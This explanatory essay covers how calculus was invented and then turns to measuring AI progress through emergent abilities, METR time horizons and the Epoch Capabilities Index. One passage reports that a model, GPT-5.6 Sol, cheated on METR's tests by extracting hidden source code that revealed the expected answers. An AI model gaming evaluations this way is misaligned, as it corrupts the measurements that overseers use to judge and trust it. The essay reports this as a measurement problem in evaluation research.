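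All three methods give the same number, but the first two need a new idea for almost every new curve. Archimedes' triangles depend on a special property of the parabola. Strips for y = x³ require a formula for sums of cubes, and Fermat had to use strips of unequal width for fractional powers. With the new rules, it takes one line each to find that the areas under x³ and √x are 1/4 and 2/3. Even y = x²√(1 + x³) can be handled, because it is the derivative of (2/9)(1 + x³)^(3/2), which gives an area of about 0.41.

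The procedure was not fully automatic. Kollerstrom (2012), in *The Birth of Calculus*, points out that anyone can find a derivative by following rules, while finding an area still means trying methods until one works. Even so, Leibniz wrote on 1 November 1675 that most of the area theorems of Cavalieri, Wallis, Barrow and others were "immediately evident from the calculus".

Some thought the step was small. In 1691 Jakob Bernoulli wrote that anyone who understood Barrow would almost certainly know Leibniz's discoveries, which differed from Barrow's only in their notation and in somewhat shortening the work. J. M. Child, who translated Barrow, thought Barrow's geometry was in theory as good as a set of algebraic rules, and that the rules had replaced it because they were more practical. So calculus let mathematicians do more with a given amount of effort and talent, but added little or nothing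 to what they could prove in principle.

### Two inventors and a late publication

Newton developed his version of calculus in 1665 and 1666, mostly at his family home while Cambridge was closed because of plague. He imagined a moving point tracing a curve, and called the speeds of its coordinates "fluxions". A tract he wrote in October 1666 contains what MacTutor considers the first clear statement of the fundamental theorem. He showed some of his work to other mathematicians but was very slow to publish.

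| Work | Written | In print |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's tract on fluxions | 1666 | Long after his death |
| Newton's *De Analysi* | 1669 | 1711 |
| Newton's *Method of Fluxions* | 1671 | 1736 |
| Leibniz's rules for derivatives | From 1675 | 1684 |
| Newton's *De Quadratura* | 1693 | 1704 |

Leibniz reached his version of calculus by thinking about differences between infinitely close values. His notes of 25–29 October 1675 contain its first ideas and the sign ∫, which mathematicians still use for integrals. The title of his 1684 paper describes a method not hindered by fractional or irrational quantities.

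In 1676 Newton wrote to Leibniz about infinite series but concealed his method of fluxions in a coded sentence. In 1699 one of Newton's supporters suggested that Leibniz had borrowed from Newton. The quarrel reached its height in 1712, when the Royal Society issued a report in Newton's favour that Newton, its president, had secretly written. Kollerstrom, who strongly favours Leibniz, quotes Newton's verdict that "Second inventors have no right". Most historians now think that the two men discovered calculus independently.

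### Faster progress after 1684

In 1690 Jakob Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the shape of a chain hanging from two points, now called a catenary. Galileo had compared it to a parabola half a century earlier. The physics gives a simple condition, which is that the chain's slope at any point is proportional to the length of chain between there and the lowest point. Calculus turns this statement about slopes into a curve. In suitable units, the height above the lowest point is

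(eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2 − 1

Near the bottom, the chain almost exactly follows the parabola x²/2. At x = 0.1 their heights differ by less than 0.1%, but at x = 2 the chain is at 2.76 and the parabola at 2. Leibniz, Christiaan Huygens and Jakob's brother Johann all published solutions in 1691.

In 1696 Johann Bernoulli set a harder problem, the brachistochrone, which asks for the curve down which a bead slides from one point to another in the least time. Earlier methods could find the best point on a curve, but this problem required finding the whole curve. The answer is a cycloid, the path of a point on the rim of a rolling wheel, and not an arc of a circle, as Galileo had believed. A bead that drops 2 metres while moving 3.14 metres sideways takes 1.00 seconds along a cycloid and 1.19 seconds down a straight ramp. Within a year Leibniz, Newton, Jakob Bernoulli and the Marquis de l'Hôpital had also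 found the answer.

L'Hôpital published the first textbook on the differential calculus in 1696. The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Kollerstrom quotes, thought it was still usable in the nineteenth century. De Morgan noted that l'Hôpital could find only one slight English work to cite, although Newton had had his method for thirty years. The rate of progress therefore changed after Leibniz published his calculus rather than when Newton invented his method.

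These problems are only suggestive evidence of that change. Mathematicians who knew calculus chose them partly to show off what it could do, and nobody has counted the equally difficult problems that went unsolved. Huygens also solved the catenary largely with older geometrical methods, so the new rules were not essential there.

### The argument from simultaneous discovery

Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, about ten years apart. The knowledge needed was therefore presumably available to any able mathematician, and someone else would soon have invented it without them.

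The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas generalized this argument in 1922. They listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They inferred that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, regardless of who makes it.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his 1961 claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so that only those made once need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was that the physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his.

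This does not make genius irrelevant. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, proposed that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. On this view, others would have found Newton's results without him, but it would have taken many people to find them all.

Losing Leibniz would probably have delayed the publication of calculus more than losing Newton. If Newton had died in the plague, Leibniz could still have made his notes in 1675 and published in 1684, since Newton's letters to him came after the notes and did not explain the method. Without Leibniz, the public might have waited until 1693, when Wallis printed an account of Newton's fluxions, or until Newton's own treatise of 1704. The delay would have been 9 to 20 years, if Newton had published on the same dates without a rival to provoke him. Merton made the related point that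 other scientists are more likely to hear of a discovery when several people make it.

### How independent were they?

Newton and Leibniz drew on many of the same sources. Newton succeeded Barrow as professor at Cambridge, and Leibniz bought Barrow's lectures in London in 1673. Leibniz later denied that Barrow had helped him. Two historians who examined Leibniz's manuscripts agreed that he had made his discoveries independently, but notes in his copy of the lectures suggest that he read parts of them between 1674 and 1676. Child doubted that either man would have completed the calculus in his lifetime without Barrow.

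This weakens the claim that calculus had two separate origins more than the claim that it was within reach. Barrow's book was available to everyone, and Gregory had published a similar proof two years earlier, so Barrow too may have been replaceable.

Jakob Bernoulli and the Japanese mathematician Takakazu Seki provide a clearer case of independent discovery from the same period. Both discovered what are now called the Bernoulli numbers, and their accounts were published posthumously, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2014) finds this case more striking than most because the two cultures were so far apart.

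Other separated groups did not converge. The Kerala school had powerful series for centuries, but its surviving texts contain no general procedure linking tangents and areas like Newton's and Leibniz's. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation, and each side developed results the other lacked for decades. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for twenty years when a Soviet colleague helped him with it.

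### How much the lists prove

Lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out discoveries made only once. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, argues that these lists show only that duplication is possible, and looks for studies that counted both kinds. In structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they find, more than one team independently found 2.9% of the structures. Several other studies found similar or lower rates.

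If the chance of an independent discovery is a constant 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else will make the discovery within twenty years. At 10% a year, that chance falls to 12%. Clancy thinks the higher rate is plausible for ideas that researchers can see will be important, because more people work on them. Calculus was probably such an idea, since many of Europe's leading mathematicians were already trying to find tangents and areas.

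We can infer little about the rate of rediscovery from the ten-year gap alone. If the chance of rediscovery was the same every year, a single wait of ten years gives a 90% confidence interval for the average wait of about 3 to nearly 200 years. We also don't know how many people tried and failed. Merton recognized that his own theory lacked this information, and warned that a discovery might stop being inevitable if too few people worked on the problem.

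*Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tests Merton's idea on 12,564 influential papers. If every discovery had the same underlying chance of being made again, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are extremely rare. Instead, a few discoveries had far more discoverers than that distribution predicts. The paper still concludes that breakthroughs are inevitable, but it treats papers as versions of the same discovery if they displaced the same earlier paper in later citations, and two papers can do that without containing the same result. The uneven pattern is also a reason not to apply an average rate to calculus.

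### What someone could have predicted in 1660

Some simultaneous discoveries had a publicly known goal. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann set out a strategy for proving the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, and two mathematicians completed proofs in 1896. Whitty considers that outcome inevitable given Riemann's strategy. Nobody had written down a comparable goal for calculus. Whitty suggests that calculus may instead fit the historian Thomas Kuhn's description of energy conservation, whose elements emerged in a "rapid and often disorderly" way before anyone combined them.

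Even Ogburn and Thomas did not think that inevitability made inventions foreseeable, and AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarizes their view as "unknowable in advance". Still, a well-informed mathematician in 1660 could have listed the growing number of curves with known tangents and areas, noticed that the methods were becoming more general, and reasonably expected someone to unify them within a few decades. This forecast would have been based on causes, since many able people were working on closely related problems and could build on each other's results.

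The same mathematician could not have described the unified method without largely inventing it, and would have had little basis for predicting its uses. The brachistochrone problem opened a new branch of mathematics about finding the best curve, surface or path. Calculus also created a logical problem that its inventors did not solve. Mathematicians treated certain quantities as non-zero in one step and zero in the next, and the philosopher George Berkeley attacked this reasoning in 1734. Mathematicians kept using the method successfully, but nobody gave it a satisfactory foundation until the nineteenth century.

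## Whether a jump lies in the technology or in the measure

Unlike seventeenth-century mathematics, computer chess has a detailed numerical record. Even so, we can describe the same progress as linear, exponential or levelling off, depending on how we measure it.

### Chess ratings

Chess programs get Elo ratings from their results against each other. With a lead of 400 points, a program's odds of winning are 10 to 1, counting a draw as half a win, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by 10. As Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, playing strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other.

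Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo lead | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Odds of winning | 1 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Share of points won | 50% | 76% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

The lead grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of points levels off, although all three rows describe the same games.

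The size of a jump also depends on the assumed trend, as it did with the Great Eastern. AI Impacts counts a jump in chess ratings in 2007 as slightly more than five years of progress. In the invented example, a sudden gain of 250 points is five years of progress if the forecaster expected the odds to grow exponentially, but about 13 years if they extended the previous year's gain in the odds as a straight line.

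However, switching between these scales cannot create or remove a jump. If the program became 250 points stronger overnight, its odds and its share of points would jump too. A metric can turn smooth progress into a jump only if it has a threshold.

### No natural unit of intelligence

Researchers disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, defines it by how efficiently a system learns new abilities, not by which abilities it already has. Forethought points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, the ranking would give only their order, just as a list of finishing places in a race doesn't show how many seconds separated the runners. Progress could be exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another, and there may be no fact about which is right.

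Reliability has the same problem. As a system's accuracy rises from 90% to 99.9%, the average gap between its mistakes grows from 10 tasks to 1,000. At 100% the gap would be infinite, but all that would have changed is that the system no longer made mistakes on those tasks. Forethought notes that METR's time horizon is somewhat like this gap. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task METR uses, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

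If a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm reaches infinity on the same date. The choice between a measure and its logarithm therefore matters more for distinguishing linear from exponential growth than for determining whether a curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

### When every step has to succeed

Many tasks have a built-in threshold, because one mistake ruins the result. If an AI agent has to get 100 steps right, and each step independently succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰.

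| Reliability of each step | Average mistakes in 100 steps | Chance that all 100 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Each row has a tenth as many mistakes as the one above. If the error rate instead started at 10% and halved every year, the agent's success rate would be 0.6% after one year, 8% after two, 28% after three and 53% after four.

That rise is steep but continuous. It would look like a jump if developers released a new model only every four years. A small test could also hide the early progress. With 90% reliability per step, the agent completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test with 100 attempts.

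The usual way of measuring jumps in years also fails when all earlier values are zero. The earlier rate of progress is then zero, so any success counts as infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes these cases. Its example is the number of Xootr scooters, which went from zero to one on the first day of production. Its claim that large jumps are rare covers only "natural and desirable metrics" on which progress has already begun.

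Real mistakes are not independent. If an agent with 99% reliability per step made all its mistakes in the same 1% of tasks, it would complete 99% of tasks instead of 37%. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, language models seemed to be gaining abilities suddenly as they grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. They plotted published test scores against the computation used in training. On a test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models did the same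 at about 10²³ operations.

Flat scores had already misled people. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one version of a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested the model's design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same broad design and about eight times as much computation as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might partly explain the jumps. They looked at the models' loss, a penalty that shrinks as a model gives the correct answer a higher probability. On six tasks, the loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were close to chance. But they could not use the loss to predict when the scores would rise.

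In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the metric was the main cause of such jumps. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes multiplication and addition problems, then scored the same answers in two ways. On longer answers, larger models improved suddenly under exact match, which gives no credit if any digit is wrong, but smoothly under edit distance, which roughly counts the wrong digits. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match. Accuracy fell as answers got longer, roughly as the many-step formula predicts.

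Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergent abilities. On a hand-made list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the squared gap between the correct option's probability and 1. If that probability rises from 45% to 55% on a question with two options, the grade goes from 0 to 1, but the Brier score only improves from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, the model's sudden improvements disappeared.

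They also created jumps deliberately. They trained image networks whose errors fell smoothly as the networks grew, then counted only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off. By this measure, the networks seemed to gain an ability abruptly.

The GPT-3 experiment is the most convincing evidence because only the scoring changed. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, since two very common metrics would account for many of the listed abilities anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that such abilities are impossible.

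Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is not much use. Wei thought a smoother metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the important metric in advance, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. Wei also cited a test of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where even the loss had a large kink.

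### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Later experiments found sudden changes that the scoring could not explain. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers, changing only the random starting point and the order of the data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the task and one that mostly could not. The two groups remained with a continuous measure of error.

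As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. A researcher who trained only one model at each size might therefore see a jump where the average of many models would rise smoothly. But the split into two groups appeared suddenly, once the models reached a certain minimum size.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found jumps during the training of language models. They studied five model sizes, with ten training runs for each. On tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct next word stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The jump came at different times in different runs, but earlier on average in larger models.

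They traced the change to attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When they copied the later patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the new ability. This is good evidence of a real change inside the model. However, the models were small and the skills narrow, and the score on a test that averages thousands of such skills could still rise smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

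### Predicting scores from smaller models

Wei asked whether anyone could predict a sudden improvement before it happened. Training loss usually falls predictably as models grow, so one approach is to forecast the loss and convert it into a test score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, rose suddenly or got worse. Small changes in the set-up could also change the pattern. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one group of models but followed a clean trend in another.

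At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got better results by predicting accuracy directly from training computation, C:

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

A and α are constants for each test. If every tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side, accuracy might rise from 1% to 10%, then to 32%, 56% and 75%. The many-step formula gives the same kind of curve if −log p for each step also shrinks as a power of computation.

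Krajewski and colleagues fitted this formula to smaller models and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across 12 tests, the average error was about two percentage points. They trained all their models in a consistent way and, for these predictions, fitted only scores at least five points above chance, so their result is compatible with the 39% result. Their method works once a model has begun to succeed, but it doesn't predict when that will happen.

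In November 2026, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues addressed that harder problem in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They gave models hints, such as part of a worked solution, so that even models that normally scored near zero got some answers right. They measured how accuracy changed with model size and the amount of hinting, then extrapolated to a larger model without hints.

One forecast of the largest model's score on a test of school mathematics problems used models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the actual score of 25.9%, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the new method's median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method.

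This answers part of Wei's challenge, because the smaller models' ordinary scores gave almost no warning. But the larger models already existed when the researchers tested their method, and the hints require a worked solution, which nobody can provide for a problem that no person or machine has solved. The school mathematics forecast also used a separate model that had seen the solutions. When the researchers used only one training run at each size instead of averaging several, the average error on that test rose from 3.3 points to 10.2, as one would expect from the random differences that Zhao and colleagues found.

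Poorly trained small models can also hide a trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried different training settings, such as how quickly a model adjusts to its errors. With four settings at each model size, they saw no regular relationship between size and loss, but with 256 they could fit an accurate one. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave out the effects of later training. Teaching a model to follow instructions can greatly change its scores without changing the computation used for its initial training, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes.

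### Which metrics to fix in advance

A smooth metric found only after a jump may explain the jump, but the jump still surprised forecasters. Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis helps forecasters only if they choose the smooth metric beforehand and know how it relates to the result they care about.

A sudden improvement is real for users if a partly correct result is worthless to them. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number does not help the sender. But the point at which a system becomes useful depends on whether people can check its work. With a 37% success rate, ten independent attempts give a 99% chance of at least one success, which may be enough for a programmer who can test each result automatically. A hospital that gets only one attempt might reject a system that succeeds 90% of the time. Steady progress can therefore cause sudden changes for different users at different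 times.

The way of counting attempts also matters. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on a very hard exam, first by average score and then by the share of questions they got right at least once in 50 attempts. The two rankings were almost unrelated.

Broad averages can hide a jump in a dangerous skill. If an index gives equal weight to 100 skills, a model that goes from 0% to 100% on one of them gains only one point.

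A forecaster should therefore write down several things before the results arrive:

- The outcome that matters and its threshold, such as completing 100-step tasks without help at least half the time, including how many attempts are allowed.
- A graded measure of the parts, such as mistakes per step, with enough tests to detect rare successes. If the true success rate is 0.1%, it takes about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.
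- The expected trend in that measure, and a formula for converting it into the outcome, both checked against earlier models.

If mistakes per step stay on trend and the success rate rises sharply when the formula predicts, the jump comes from the threshold and the forecast was right. If mistakes per step suddenly fall far below their trend, the technology itself has jumped. If the success rate rises sharply earlier than predicted while mistakes per step stay on trend, the formula has left something out, perhaps because the agent has learned to correct its own mistakes.

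## What measurements of AI progress from 2019 to 2026 show

Researchers chose the general measures of AI progress since 2019 only after much of that progress had happened. METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and researchers at Epoch AI published the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) later that year. Both groups filled in the earlier part of their trends by testing older models or collecting their old scores. Both measures show progress speeding up in about 2024.

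### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

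Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours at 50% reliability, and its odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. It will complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% reliability is therefore half an hour.

A two-hour horizon describes how hard the work is, measured by how long it takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. The people METR times know little about a task beforehand, so its two-hour tasks are ones a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

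### The doubling time has shortened

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave these estimates.

| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023–2025 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024–2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The periods in the table overlap, so early and late progress differ more than it suggests. But some of the measured speed comes from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. With the old tasks, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 onward and 109 days from 2024 onward.

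The time-horizon scale may also have exaggerated the change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, so its successors started in the range where the horizon is easier to raise.

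This cannot explain how fast time horizons have grown since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already past the easy stretch, with a horizon of an hour. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, a doubling every 97 days. If its true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's confidence interval, the doubling time was still only 144 days.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI time horizons doubled about every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but they had not, and Greenblatt saw no very large jumps.

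Forecasters who noticed the faster pace still had trouble deciding how much to rely on it. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to over 100 hours. METR's November update gave a horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. That was at the top of her January range and well below her March guess, though the year was not yet over.

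### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks on which the agent fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest.

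Cheating made AI progress even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The test result depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
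|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's November update, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

Other errors are smaller. In March, METR (2026) estimated that uncertain task lengths might be inflating the best models' horizons, and that correcting for this could lower them by about 30%, with a range of 0–60%. METR also ignores people who try a task and fail, and ErnestScribbler found that including them raised horizons by 28–47%. An error that changes all models' horizons by the same percentage would leave the doubling time unchanged. But if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the doubling time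 could be wrong too, and outsiders don't have the data to check.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most AI tests are useful for only a few years, or even months, before the best models score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to combine old and new tests on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test depends on its capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

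score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here α measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. If α is 1, a model scores 88% when its capability is two units above the difficulty and 12% when it is two units below.

Ho and colleagues fitted all the values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 tests. Two models can be compared even if they weren't scored on the same test, as long as other models' scores connect them. The calculation doesn't use the models' release dates, so it doesn't force progress to look smooth.

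The formula does not fix a scale, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A gain of ten points multiplies a model's odds of success on a given test by a fixed factor, much as a gain in Elo multiplies a chess program's odds of winning. A model's score predicted the logarithm of its METR time horizon fairly well, so steady gains in the index correspond roughly to exponential growth in time horizons.

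A single number leaves out differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that some of Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on a test involving images.

Epoch AI gives these scores for some of the models that led the index.

| Released | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
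| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led for about a year, and no later model led for much more than three months. A forecaster who extended the previous year's trend in February 2024 would have predicted almost no progress, but the best score rose 16 points over the next ten months.

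### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which asks models to write machine learning code for unusual problems.

The researchers tried eight curves on each metric:

- One straight line.
- Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest.
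- A line that could change slope once, if the data justified it.
- Five curves that get steeper over time, in order of how fast they grow: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

Because the METR metric is a logarithm, any curve that steepens there means growth faster than exponential.

Epoch AI tested the curves much as Nagy and colleagues had tested cost trends. It fitted each curve to early data, predicted later scores, then added the next score and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used scores up to June 2024. The researchers had decided beforehand to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also tried four ways of selecting the data, such as using only record-setting models or only the major companies' main releases, and their conclusions held for all four.

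Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of straight lines did best across those three. Reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved two to three times as fast.

The study could not establish what kind of acceleration this was, because several of the steepening curves predicted almost equally well. Six months is too short to tell them apart. Suppose an index stands at 150 and is rising by 14 points a year. A straight line reaches 157 after six months. If the slope is also rising by 3 points a year, a quadratic reaches 157.4, and so does a hyperbola with the same initial slope and acceleration. Epoch AI's margin of error for a recent ECI score is about three points either way, so nobody could detect differences this small. After five years, the line would be at 220, the quadratic at 258 and the hyperbola at 301, and the hyperbola would reach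 infinity in the tenth year.

The two lines were also drawn with hindsight. By 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had been important, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for models that didn't exist yet. The cause of the difference between the lines is also uncertain, because within a few months developers began training models to reason step by step, used much more reinforcement learning, and gave models more computing power when answering.

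### A small jump and a large change of rate

In September 2026, Epoch AI repeated the two-line fit for the ECI with newer data. It found gains of 6 points a year for the earlier models and 14 for reasoning models.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, the new line was at 137.3 and the old one at 132.6. This 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old rate, far less than the ten years AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity. By June 2026, the gap between the new line and an extension of the old one had grown to 18 points. The steeper slope accounts for about three-quarters of this gap and the jump for the rest.

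OpenAI's o1-mini was the first sign of a change, but it was easy to miss because its score of 136.6 was just inside the 90% range that Epoch AI calculates for the next record on the old trend. In December 2024, o1 scored well above that range. A forecaster would therefore have needed about three months to be confident that the trend had changed, and probably longer, because Epoch AI calculated the range using data from later models that the forecaster would not have had.

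The newer records show little sign of another change. GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June were both less than two points above the 14-point line. By mid-August, no model in the data had beaten Fable 5, and the line was about two points above its score. o1's record stood for longer, so this is only weak evidence of a slowdown.

### Programming and mathematics are special cases

The metrics that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

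WeirdML is a possible example, because a single straight line fitted its results best. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused their training on. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the test could easily have missed an acceleration.

Results outside software are uneven. METR (2026) found that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. Time horizons in other fields also grew exponentially, so a short horizon doesn't necessarily mean slow growth. Epoch AI had models play a complex board game repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from experience. Newsroom America reports that models did worse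 than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments.

Real work may also be harder than the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that forecasters had inferred from ECI scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. We should expect some gap, because the companies' employees choose different work from METR's and may judge success differently. But OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly than the inferred one between June and October 2026, which is more troubling for anyone extending METR's trend.

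### Was Claude Mythos Preview on trend?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and many people took its skill at finding security flaws as a sign that progress had sped up again. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the evidence for this depended on which version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was used. Outsiders estimated the model's ECI at about 161, possibly a little less. Epoch AI's trend line was then at 159.5, so the model was at most about six weeks ahead of the trend. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months.

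Benjamin Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks. The size of the apparent acceleration also depended on where Anthropic placed the start of the new trend. Anthropic calculated that its rate of progress had risen 1.9-fold if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. The slope depends too heavily on one model to be a good basis for extrapolation.

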